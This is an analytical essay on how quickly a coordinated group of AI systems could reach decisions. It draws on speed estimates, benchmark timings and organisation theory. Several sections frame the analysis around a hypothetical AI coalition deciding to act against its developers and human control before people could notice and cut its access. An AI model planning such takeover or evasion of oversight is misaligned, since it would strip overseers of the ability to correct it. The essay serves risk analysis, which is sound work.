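# How fast a unified group of AI systems could decide

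## The claim that a united AI would decide almost instantly

Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI involve a group of AI systems that act together against human interests. The group might be thousands of running copies of one model, or several different models that have agreed to cooperate. Writers often assume that such a group would decide what to do almost instantly. Large human organisations take weeks or months over big decisions because people think slowly, disagree, protect their own positions and have to schedule meetings. AI systems that run at machine speed and share a single goal would seem to avoid these delays.

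If a hostile group of AI systems needed three weeks to choose a plan, people would have three weeks to notice something odd and cut off its access to computers, whereas a group that decided in a second would give them no warning. Few writers fully defend the assumption that a united AI would decide almost instantly. It combines an argument about how fast digital minds could think with a separate one about how little they would disagree.

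### Fast minds

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, gives a vivid version of the argument from speed. A transistor can switch roughly a billion times a second, while a brain cell can fire about a hundred times a second, which makes the transistor about ten million times faster. Critch shows people a slow-motion film of a station platform, in which the waiting passengers look almost like statues. He then asks them to picture a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than humans, and so live through ten million years of their own time. In this picture, people are about as quick as plants. Taken literally, the ratio means that thirty days of human deliberation would take the AI systems about a quarter of a second.

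But the ratio compares components, and a thought needs many components to work one after another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for this in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a computer needs a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike. At a billion operations a second, the computer could do the work of a million spikes a second, which is still 10,000 times the rate of the fastest neurons. At that speed the thirty days take a little over four minutes. They present this as a point about what physics allows on hardware that existed in 2025, and do not predict how many operations a real digital mind would use.

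Power and heat also limit how fast a large system can run, and some readers who like Critch's argument would rather defend a speedup of one hundred times. Thirty days would then become about seven hours, which is far longer than a quarter of a second but would still astonish a government or a company board. None of these estimates is based on measurements of how fast AI systems actually work.

All of them concern serial speed, which is how fast one chain of thought advances. A data centre can also run a million chains in parallel. This helps it compare a million options, but helps much less with a long argument in which each step depends on the one before.

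### One mind in many places

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* is an early list of the advantages that software minds might have over people, including greater serial speed, the ability to make copies, better communication and "perfect co-operation". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives an example of such co-operation in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies set the strategy for every product, review every change to the code and conduct every negotiation.

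Such a firm, Patel argues, would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when someone acting on another's behalf has their own interests or information. A manager may hide bad news from the chief executive or defend a failing project to protect their career, but a copy of the chief executive would have no separate career to protect. Patel also expects the copies to share their internal representations directly, without putting them into words, so they would hardly ever misunderstand each other. The company would run far more like a single mind than any company can today. He gives this only a 25% chance of being roughly right.

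The essay *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* goes further, arguing that prices, contracts and property exist because people cannot see one another's thoughts, and that a general AI would have no use for them: "Coordination happens at silicon speed without contracts." On this account, an AI that has mastered contract law could give another AI the relevant weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and the recipient would gain years of experience within milliseconds.

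Commenters on the essay doubted that sharing would be so easy. An instance, meaning one running copy of a model with its own context and memory, can receive another instance's notes only until its own context is full. One commenter compared borrowed weights to borrowed software, which takes effort to integrate and may carry something harmful. The author replied that a short summary would be enough in most cases. That may be true for ordinary jobs, but it is less clear for a decision on which everything depends, because a summary could leave out the detail that matters.

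### Why slow deciders might lose

Whether such speed is dangerous depends partly on what people can do in the same time. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that whatever plan an unaligned AI might follow to shape the distant future, people with comparable resources could follow a similar plan and gain comparable influence. The name comes from game theory, where the second player in certain symmetrical games cannot have a guaranteed win because the first player could have used the same strategy.

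Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and using an equally good strategy. By symmetry, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the future. Christiano treats the assumption as a useful approximation and lists many ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build clever AI systems without being able to make them share human aims.

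Slow decisions could also undermine the symmetry. Against an opponent that thinks a hundred times faster, people get less than four days of thought for every year of thought the opponent gets. Some plans also reward only the side that moves first. The victim of a disabling surprise attack, for example, cannot respond by launching the same attack. A defender of the assumption can fairly answer that people need only have some equally good plan available, perhaps one they adopt well in advance, and need not copy the opponent's plan after seeing it. But a committee that meets once a week cannot use a plan that depends on reacting within seconds.

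People could get around this by handing the fast decisions to AI systems of their own. Christiano expects something like this in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, where AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems, along with ordinary law enforcement and any fighting, partly because decisions come too quickly for people. Humans then find it hard to follow events or to intervene, but their slowness does no harm as long as the monitoring systems keep acting on behalf of humans. An article from the United Nations University instead proposes deliberate friction, with validation steps and human checks in diplomacy, strategic planning and nuclear command. This reduces the danger of hasty escalation, but it slows only the systems that comply with it.

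### What counts as deciding

Decision latency is the time from when a matter calls for a decision to when the actor commits to a course. Eisenhardt (1989) used a similar measure in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, a study of eight makers of small computers. She measured from the first deliberate step, such as calling a meeting or looking for information, to the commitment to act. The decisions took between six weeks and eighteen months. This measure leaves out any time before the executives noticed they had something to decide, so the full decision latency would have been longer.

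Eight firms in one industry are a weak basis for comparison, and Shepherd (2020) still found relatively few studies of the speed of strategic decisions, with conflicting results. People can decide much faster in a crisis. President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba, and he announced a naval blockade on 22 October after his advisers had argued in secret. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet duty officer Stanislav Petrov took only minutes to judge that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was false.

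Much of the criticism of Critch's picture concerns how long a decision takes to carry out, which is separate from how long it takes to make. A drone with a faster computer does not fly a hundred times faster, and building a factory still requires waiting for concrete to set. Those objections may be right, but they leave open how soon the order to build the factory could be given. The time for a physical step, such as a trial run, counts as part of the decision only when the actor must see the result before choosing.

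### Three different actors under one name

Here, "unified actor" means a set of instances that pursue one goal and would accept one plan. Discussions of a "united AI" tend to conflate three different things.

The simplest case is a single process, in which one instance works through one chain of thought. It has no other instances to consult, so its delay depends on its serial speed and what it still needs to find out. The estimates of Critch and of Yudkowsky and Soares apply most directly to this case.

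A united AI could also consist of many copies of one model. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that when copies cooperate, it may be useful to think of the whole collective as one general AI. The copies start with the same weights and may have the same aims, but their information diverges as each works on its own task. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered software reproductions of human brains, whose copies would drift apart after copying and then have to deal with one another. He argued that evolutionary pressures would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the whole. This argument explains how such groups could come to prevail, but it does not show that every batch of copies would be a superorganism from the start.

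Another case is a bargain among models with different aims, perhaps from rival companies. Dai (2008) pointed out in *Trade or merge?* that two corporations that want to cooperate can do either. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows more than the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the people who act for the merged company must be kept in line. Dai thought that merging might suit two AI systems much better than it suits companies, because they could create a third AI to pursue their joint aims. He developed the idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, where the parties combine their utility functions, the numerical scores by which each ranks possible outcomes. He also thought that an AI that lets people shut it down or alter it could hardly merge with one that does not.

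Dai distinguishes copies from mergers. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he notes that copies loyal to one person could run large parts of an economy without explicit utility functions, so they would have nothing to merge. Different models face a harder task because they must pick one of many possible deals that would leave all of them better off than no deal. Reading each other's code might help them enforce a deal, but it would not settle how to divide the gains. A coalition, meaning any AI systems that act together, can therefore be a unified actor from the start or become one only after a negotiation. Critch's ratio and Patel's firm are very weak evidence of how long that negotiation would take.

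### Where the time goes

Decision latency has four parts, and machine speed bears on each of them differently.

*Thinking* covers working out the options and their likely results. Here the argument from speed is at its strongest.

*Agreeing and checking* covers everything the members must do to settle on one plan and be confident that they have settled on it. In political science, a veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed for a change, and the argument from unity amounts to claiming that a united AI has only one. Even so, the members have to exchange what they know. A message traveling at the speed of light takes about a fifteenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth, which would feel like more than a week to a mind running ten million times faster than a human one.

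*Waiting for outside facts* is the time until the actor learns something it cannot work out for itself, such as whether a test succeeded, how a court ruled or what an opponent did next. Patel's essay gives the best argument that an AI could avoid this wait. His AI chief executive simulates several years of the market to predict how regulators would likely treat a takeover bid, instead of waiting to find out. A good enough simulation would replace the wait with computation, which machines can speed up. But Patel also accepts that a firm's planning needs a slower outside check, which today comes from profits and losses, because a large firm's plans can otherwise drift away from market demand. The accuracy of a simulation of regulators likewise depends on the latest evidence of how they behave.

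An actor is *waiting for a good moment* when it could commit now but delays because it expects to do better later. At Alpha, one of the firms that Eisenhardt studied, the executives agreed that the chief executive made the decision alone. The firm still took twelve months to decide, and he committed just before the annual planning conference. This kind of waiting counts toward decision latency only while the group keeps the choice open. If a group has fixed its plan and is waiting for a certain date to act, it has already decided.

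A rule from computer engineering shows what follows when only some of these parts get faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that the part of a task which cannot be sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If a fraction *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the remainder stays the same, then

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the gain never exceeds 1/(1 − *p*).

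Suppose a human organisation takes thirty days to make a decision, with ten days spent on analysis, ten on bargaining and ten waiting for facts. If analysis and bargaining became a thousand times faster, they would take about half an hour in total, but the wait would still be ten days, so the decision would take about a third of the original time. Raising the speedup from a thousand to Critch's ten million would save only about another half-hour. The overall gain would be much larger if less of the original thirty days were spent waiting.

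| Time spent waiting for facts | Total if the rest runs 1,000 times faster | Total if the rest runs ten million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days and 29 minutes | 10 days |
| 1 day | 1 day and 42 minutes | 1 day |
| 1 hour | 1 hour and 43 minutes | 1 hour |
| None | 43 minutes | A quarter of a second |

So the claim is correct when the actor can settle a matter entirely from what it already knows and its members agree as fast as they think. Otherwise, it cannot reach the speed in the bottom row, and better chips do not bring it any closer.

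The ten-day wait in the example could be shorter. An actor that expects a decision to come up can collect the facts beforehand, or it can accept more risk and commit without them. The wait may also shrink if the facts come from other software, as the result of a computer test does. Other corrections make the machines' advantage smaller. A competent human team would continue its analysis and bargaining while it waited for the facts, and would finish in twenty days instead of thirty, so the machines' ten days would be only twice as fast. A fast actor might also use its speed to think more. Patel expects a firm to buy its AI chief executive millions of subjective hours of planning, because a single better decision could be worth billions of dollars. During a ten-day wait, a mind running a thousand times faster than a human one would have the equivalent of 27 years to reconsider.

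## How fast AI systems think and work today

Judging by writing speed, no leading AI model in late 2026 thinks a thousand times faster than a person. A language model reasons by writing text, much of which the user never sees, so the best available measure of its serial speed is the number of tokens it writes each second. Tokens are pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.

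### Tokens and words

A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, so the model writes about 30 times as fast as a person talks.

Most leading models are slower than that. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 45 to 49 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra*). It measured 66 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57 for Claude Opus 5, both from Anthropic (*Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*).

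AI models run much faster on specialised chips. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, which is up to 14 times the model's standard speed. Cerebras has also run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at close to 1,000 tokens a second, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model*.

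| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of human speech | Thirty days of human deliberation would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45–49 | about 14 | 2 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | about 20 | 1.5 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | about 225 | 3.2 hours |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | nearly 1,000 | about 300 | 2.4 hours |
| Critch's ratio | – | ten million | a quarter of a second |

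Critch's ratio is more than 30,000 times that of even the fastest of these systems. The hundredfold speedup that some of his readers preferred to defend is much more accurate, since it falls between the speedups of the ordinary services and the specialised chips.

Speech is only a rough stand-in for thought. People can judge a face or a chess position without words, and a model does a lot of calculation for every token. But even if the comparison were off by a factor of ten, the gap would still be at least in the thousands.

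### Why transistor speed is the wrong yardstick

At 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds. In that time, the transistor in Critch's comparison could switch 20 million times and the brain cell could fire only twice. The model as a whole therefore has very little of the transistor's speed advantage over the brain cell.

One reason is that the model has to generate tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it. It runs the text so far through its whole network to choose a token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

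Another is that the chip must read the model's weights from memory again and again. On the graphics chips that run most large models, this traffic sets the pace, as Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) explains. If *W* is the amount of data the chip must read for each token and *B* is how much it can read per second, then

time per token ≥ *W* / *B*.

If a chip must read 100 gigabytes of weights to produce each token and can read 5,000 gigabytes a second, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds. A single chain of thought therefore cannot exceed 50 tokens a second, however fast the transistors switch. Splitting the weights among several chips shortens the reading time, but the chips must then exchange partial results many times per token.

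Chip makers have long found it easier to do more things at once than to do one thing faster. In the 1980s, the speed of a processor on a single sequence of instructions grew by 52% a year, but by 2018 the rate had fallen to 3%, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Cerebras speeds up sequential work by making each chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of fast memory, so that the model's weights stay on the chip. But about half of all requests from coding agents are too long for Cerebras' systems, according to the investment firm Activant Capital's *Speed was a niche, now it's strategic* (2026).

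Software can reduce the need to generate tokens one at a time. For Kimi K2.6, Cerebras used speculative decoding, in which a process that takes little compute predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. Inception's Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which drafts a whole stretch of text and then refines it over several passes. Inception gives its speed as 1,009 tokens a second, though AI := Driven (2026), a site that tracks AI releases, reports an independent measurement of about 655. Both methods help, but neither has taken a model far beyond a thousand tokens a second in these tests.

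Companies also choose to run their models below top speed. Once a chip has read some weights, it can use them to compute the next token for many users at once. This raises throughput, the total number of tokens the machine produces each second, and makes each token cheaper. It also raises latency, because every user waits while the chip does everyone's work. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.8 that writes up to 2.5 times faster, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward*. A group of AI systems with its own data centre could likewise run fewer chains of thought, each faster than the standard speeds in the table.

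Running more copies of a model raises throughput but does not speed up any single chain of thought. Cerebras timed two models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast finished in 11 hours and 11 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 in 78 hours and 27 minutes. With 2,500 copies, either model could assign one question to each copy and finish when the slowest copy did. On a single question, the copies could only try different approaches, which would save time if the hard part was finding the right one.

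### How long whole tasks take

Most useful work also involves waiting for tools, tests and networks. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated how long AI models took on each task in AA-Briefcase, a test in which they build financial models, board presentations and similar documents from the files of long projects. GPT-5.5 took 11 minutes, Claude Opus 4.8 about 23 and Claude Fable 5 about 28.5. Fable 5 spent over 25 of those minutes writing around 139,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and its tools ran for about three minutes. Across the models, tools took up only about 12% of the time.

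The tools' small share of the time matters more as models get faster. At 750 tokens a second, Fable 5 would finish its writing in about three minutes, but the tools would still take another three. Generating tokens eight times faster would therefore make the whole task less than five times faster.

Cerebras found a similar gap when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a set of work tasks from 44 occupations that OpenAI compiled. Ultrafast finished whole tasks 5.6 times faster than the standard service. If it wrote tokens 14 times faster throughout, Amdahl's law implies that about 12% of the original time did not shrink, so faster writing alone could not make the tasks more than about nine times faster. This 12% matches the share of time spent on tools in AA-Briefcase partly by luck, because the tasks were different and 14 times is the most that OpenAI promises.

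Operating ordinary software can take longer. In simulations of the time needed for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra also scored higher. Taking fewer steps is one way to save time. On a version of GDPval, Astra took 24 turns per task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, although Astra's work was somewhat worse, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

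Experiments can take longer than the thinking between them. OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and check the results the next morning. The company says that with Ultrafast they can get through several rounds in a working day. That is a large improvement, but probably well short of fourteenfold.

### Sixty hours on HAWK

Research problems can take AI systems days. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist attack by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

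Several instances worked in parallel with occasional guidance from one researcher. They read the published work, reasoned about the mathematics and ran experiments. One instance rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages the two agreed that they had an attack. Having a second instance probably saved time here, because one working alone might have dropped the idea.

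Two years is almost 300 times as long as 60 hours, but the experts also did other things during those two years, so this ratio doesn't measure how much faster the model worked. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. A problem that required a new kind of mathematics might take much longer.

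Running the finished attack against HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores, according to The Hacker News (2026). Faster reasoning would not shorten the run, though more cores might.

Anthropic's other result, an attack on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, shows how much work an AI system can do in parallel. Claude Mythos Preview wrote a billion tokens in about a week. A single chain writing 50 tokens a second would have needed more than seven months, so dozens of chains probably ran at the same time.

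Two researchers then needed nearly a month to gain confidence that the AES attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack would take far too much computation to run, so the researchers had to follow the argument. They were not experts in cryptography, and AI systems might have checked it much faster. But a plan to take control from people would resemble the AES attack in that no one could run the whole thing beforehand to see whether it worked.

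### AI and people on the same tasks

Few studies time AI systems and people on the same work. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, models can do certain professional tasks about 100 times faster than human experts. At that rate, a model would do eight hours of human work in about five minutes. The figure is rough and covers only some tasks, but it is far more consistent with the measured writing speeds than with a ratio of ten million. A model's speed advantage on such tasks can exceed its advantage over human speech because people also spend time typing, looking things up and correcting what they have written.

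AI systems can also be compared with people by how many actions they need to complete a task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, when its setup let it reuse its earlier reasoning. This does not show that Astra finished sooner, but if each action were a day-long experiment, needing half as many would halve the time spent on experiments.

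### Longer thought for harder questions

A fast system can use its speed to reason at greater length. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, and Artificial Analysis timed each one on its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of science, coding and office work.

| Effort | Minutes per task | Score | Seconds before the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 43 | 3 |
| Medium | 6.6 | 52 | 6 |
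| High | 8.0 | 55 | 37 |
| Extra high | 9.4 | 55 | 97 |
| Maximum | 19.2 | 57 | 200 |

Maximum effort takes six times as long as low effort and scores 14 points higher. It takes twice as long as extra high effort but scores only two points higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a similar pattern for Claude Fable 5.1, whose token use varied elevenfold for scores between 58 and 66 on an earlier version of the index.

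A group that moved to chips 14 times faster and also went from low to maximum effort would decide only a little more than twice as fast as before. Whether it would choose maximum effort depends on what it stood to lose by waiting. It could accept the weaker analysis from low effort if it expected people to shut it down within the hour, but it might think for much longer to gain a small improvement in its odds if it felt safe and had only one chance to act.

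Better models can also reach the same quality with less reasoning. In September 2026, Astra matched Fable 5.1's score on the index while writing about 27,000 tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000. If both wrote at the same speed, Astra would be almost three times faster.

Stopping early also has risks. When Anthropic first asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the known attacks on AES, the model quickly and wrongly concluded that there was nothing to find and gave up. It succeeded only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new.

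### How far the measurements carry over

Models could become faster than they are today. Ultrafast made an existing model up to 14 times faster by running it on different hardware, and another tenfold gain would not be surprising. At 10,000 tokens a second, a model would write about 3,000 times faster than people speak, and thirty days of deliberation would take about a quarter of an hour. Fable 5's office tasks would then need only 14 seconds of writing, but would still take more than three minutes unless the tools, many of which are software, also got faster.

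Tokens may also become a worse measure of thought. In November 2026, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, a looped transformer, meaning it passes its work through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Such a model could do more of its reasoning between tokens, so its writing speed would be a poor measure of how fast it thinks.

The tests are also a poor guide to how long a system would deliberate before an irreversible step. In almost all of them, a person sets the task and timing ends when the model submits its work. A group of AI systems deciding whether to act against its developers would have to notice without prompting that it had a decision to make, and judge for itself when it had thought long enough.

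## Organisation theory: the delay left when nobody disagrees

Having only one veto player would not guarantee that a united AI decides quickly. The term "veto player" comes from the political scientist George Tsebelis, whose book *Veto Players* (2002) compares governments by how many people or bodies must agree to a policy change and how far apart their preferences are. His theory predicts how far a government can move from the status quo, but not how long the move will take.

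### What veto players explain

Suppose a country taxes income at 20%, and each veto player will accept any rate that is closer to their favourite than 20% is. A president who wants 30% would accept anything from 20% to 40%, and a parliament that wants 24% would accept anything from 20% to 28%. They can agree only on a rate between 20% and 28%. If a second chamber that wants 18% gains a veto, no change is possible, because that chamber would accept only a lower rate. Tsebelis calls the set of changes that every veto player would accept the winset of the status quo. An extra veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but cannot enlarge it.

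Without the parliament and the second chamber, the president could set the rate at 30%. The calculation doesn't include how long the president needed to work out that 30% was the right rate. The chief executive of Alpha, the computer maker, decided alone, and the decision still took twelve months.

Bargaining takes time, so removing veto players should usually also speed up a decision. In a coalition government it may remove most of the delay. But Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, point out that organisations face two separate obstacles. People may want different things, and even people who want the same thing must talk, write, read and think to act together. Economists have studied the second obstacle on its own, in models where every member has the same goal.

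### Eleven steps for 1,024 reports

The best known of these models is in Radner's *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993). Radner treats managers as processors that can each handle only a limited amount of information at a time, and looks for the arrangement with the shortest delay for a given number of managers.

Suppose a firm has 1,024 proposals, with a report on each, and wants to find the best one. In one step, a manager can read one report, compare it with the best so far and keep the better one. A manager working alone needs 1,024 steps.

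Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, describe how to build Radner's faster hierarchy. With 512 managers, each gets two reports and has picked the better one after two steps. Half of the managers then pass their choice to a colleague, who compares it with their own. That leaves 256 candidates after the third step, 128 after the fourth, and a single winner after the eleventh. In general, *P* managers can process *N* reports in

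delay = *N*/*P* + log₂ *P* steps,

where *P* is a power of two that divides *N*. The first term is the time to read the raw reports, and the second is the number of times the managers can halve the list of candidates.

The resulting organisation looks odd. The top manager reads two raw reports like everyone else and has nine direct subordinates, one with 255 people below them and another with none. It is faster than more conventional hierarchies because senior managers keep working when they would otherwise be waiting for their juniors.

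| Arrangement | Managers | Steps | At a day per step | At a minute per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One manager alone | 1 | 1,024 | 2.8 years | 17 hours |
| One chief with 32 subordinates | 33 | 64 | 64 days | 64 minutes |
| Radner's hierarchy, small | 32 | 37 | 37 days | 37 minutes |
| Pyramid with two subordinates per manager | 511 | 20 | 20 days | 20 minutes |
| Radner's hierarchy, large | 512 | 11 | 11 days | 11 minutes |

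Hiring another 512 managers would not save any time. Each manager would start with one report instead of two, which saves a step, but the list would then have to be halved once more. The minimum is therefore 1 + log₂ *N* steps, however large the staff. Van Zandt (1994), in *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, notes that the extra step comes from the time it takes to pass messages. If all the managers could read and write in one shared memory, as the processors in some parallel computers can, they would need only log₂ *N* steps, or ten here.

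This minimum grows slowly. A thousand reports would take 11 steps, and a million would take 21. The minimum is measured in steps rather than hours, so Radner's model allows a fast group to finish in a second.

### How long a step takes an AI system

Unlike Radner's managers, AI systems also read much faster than they write. To estimate how long AI agents take, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) assume in *Avalon-M1* that the agents read 15,000 tokens a second and write 50. At those rates, an instance would take a thirtieth of a second to read a 500-token report and ten seconds to write one.

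Radner's large hierarchy would then be a poor choice, because it needs about ten summaries written one after another, which would take about 100 seconds. A single instance could read all 1,024 reports in 34 seconds and write its decision in another ten, if its context could hold half a million tokens. Thirty-two instances that each read 32 reports, with one more to read their summaries, would need only about 22 seconds, almost all of it spent writing. Supporters of Patel's automated firm could add that copies might one day merge what they know without writing it down, which would save most of those 22 seconds.

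These figures don't include time for thought. If each instance spent 28 minutes on its part, as Claude Fable 5 did on a typical office task, the two-layer arrangement would take about an hour, and ten layers would take nearly five hours. So a group of AI systems has good reason to use few layers and give each member a lot to read.

Radner's formula also applies only to problems that managers can split up and combine in any grouping, such as adding numbers or finding the largest. Choosing a plan may not be like that, because two plans that look mediocre separately might work very well together, and a manager might discard one before anyone has seen the other. The group would then need further rounds of discussion, or one member who considers everything at once.

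### Mistakes on the way to the top

Radner assumes that managers never make mistakes. Schulte and Grüner ask what happens if a manager sometimes discards the better of two options. They prove that the fastest hierarchy also makes better decisions than both of the conventional ones.

Working in parallel can be much more accurate as well as faster. Suppose each comparison is right 95% of the time. With 512 managers in Radner's hierarchy, the best of the 1,024 proposals has to win ten comparisons, so it is chosen about 60% of the time. A manager working alone would choose it only about 2% of the time, because it would have to win hundreds of comparisons on average.

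A 60% chance of finding the best proposal is still poor for a high-stakes decision. If three managers made each comparison and the majority ruled, the chance would rise to about 93%, but this would take three times as many managers and perhaps ten extra steps to count the votes. It would also work only if the three made their mistakes independently. Copies of one model may well make the same mistake, though not always. On HAWK, one instance rescued the crucial idea after another had rejected it.

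Garicano and Prat describe a related result by Prat, that teams whose members see the world the same way do better when their actions have to fit together, while mixed teams do better at searching for something new. By that reasoning, copies of one model should be better at carrying out a joint plan than at finding one. A group could make up for this by giving its members different instructions or including other models, but it would then have more differences to reconcile.

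Spreading evidence among members slows a group's decision even when nobody discards any of it. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of methods, members who exchange messages take longer to reach any given level of accuracy than a central system that sees all the evidence. A group of AI systems could avoid this delay by giving all its evidence to one instance, as long as that instance can hold it all.

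### Summaries that are already old

In Radner's example, the managers have all the reports at the start, and nothing changes while they work. Real organisations constantly receive new information. Van Zandt and Radner (1996), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, consider a firm that must repeatedly predict its total demand from many sales offices' figures. A manager who spends time reading a subordinate's summary has less time for today's figures. The paper compares this to choosing between today's newspaper and a subordinate's account of the past five days' news. In one of its examples, the summary is always worth less than a fresh figure, so one manager working alone does best, even if extra managers cost nothing.

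Large organisations can avoid part of the problem. Van Zandt and Radner (1999) explain in a later version of the paper that a decision can combine old figures from many offices with fresh figures from a few, so a larger firm does not always make worse predictions.

Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, work out when fresh but partial information is better than complete but older information. In their simplest case, someone wants to know the current average of two independent, changing signals, and can have either one signal's value now or both values from some time ago. Let *T* be the time in which an old reading loses about 86% of its predictive value. The single fresh reading is better once the pair is more than 0.35*T* old, because by then the pair has lost half of its value.

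What this threshold implies for AI systems depends heavily on what they are watching. If the relevant facts about a human institution have a *T* of ten days, a complete picture stays better than one fresh reading for about three and a half days, so a hierarchy that needs 11 minutes to assemble the picture loses almost nothing. If the group is watching a computer network defended by other AI systems, *T* might be ten minutes. The picture would then lose its advantage after about three and a half minutes, which is less time than the hierarchy needs to assemble it, and the members would do better to act on what each could see. They would do better still by combining the old picture with their own fresh readings, an option that Moeller and Krishnamachari leave out of their comparison.

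A group can also choose how much information to gather. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, study a firm that averages noisy readings of something that keeps changing. If the firm updates its estimate at every step, the expected squared error is

error = *a*/*n* + *b* × *d*,

where *n* is the number of readings, *d* is the delay in steps, *a* measures the noise in one reading and *b* measures how much the world changes per step. More readings reduce the noise but take longer to combine. Suppose that combining them takes log₂ *n* steps and that *a* is 100 times *b*. Among powers of two, the best number of readings is then 64, even if managers are free. If the world changed ten times faster, it would be eight.

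Suppose the managers become a thousand times faster while the world changes at the same rate as before. The world then changes a thousandth as much during each step, and the best number of readings rises from 64 to about 65,000. The firm uses part of its extra speed to combine these additional readings, which takes 16 steps instead of six, so it decides only about 375 times faster.

Van Zandt (2002), in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, finds the same two opposing effects in a model of whole firms. A faster-changing environment favours smaller hierarchies that leave more decisions to lower levels, while faster managers favour larger, more centralised hierarchies. If managers' pay is negligible and both speeds rise by the same factor, the two effects cancel exactly. Van Zandt adds that better information technology also speeds up a firm's competitors,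 which makes its environment change faster. A unified group of AI systems that faced only people would therefore get the full benefit of its speed, but one that faced equally fast AI systems might keep up with events no better than a human firm among human rivals.

Leaving decisions to lower levels can also mean that the top works with older information. In an earlier model by Van Zandt, a central office divides resources among many shops. With 1,024 shops, the office uses information that is 14 steps old. If 32 divisions each divide resources among 32 shops, the divisions use information only nine steps old, but the central office's information is now 18 steps old. Using divisions suits a group whose members can mostly act separately. A decision to move against human control would commit everyone, so the group would have to make it at the top, where the information is oldest.

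### An organisation made of copies

Zarov and colleagues built something close to Radner's firm out of AI systems. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to act as both a chief executive and up to eight specialists. Every agent has the same weights, and training rewarded them only for their joint result. The agents post on a message board, share files and can read one another's full working notes.

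Coordination still took 12% of the agents' working time on long tasks with one specialist and 30% with eight. If every agent had needed to talk to every other at the rate seen with one specialist, nine agents would have spent nearly all their time talking. The measured figures instead fit a hierarchy, in which the share of time spent on coordination levels off as the group grows. Nine agents are too few to show whether it would stay level in a group of a thousand.

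During training, the chief executives increasingly hired lead engineers, much as theories like Radner's would predict. But these leads did more of the building than anyone else, and mostly did not summarise other agents' work. The chief executives followed the projects by reading the leads' notes. This supports Patel's side of the argument, since agents have less need to write reports when everyone can read their notes.

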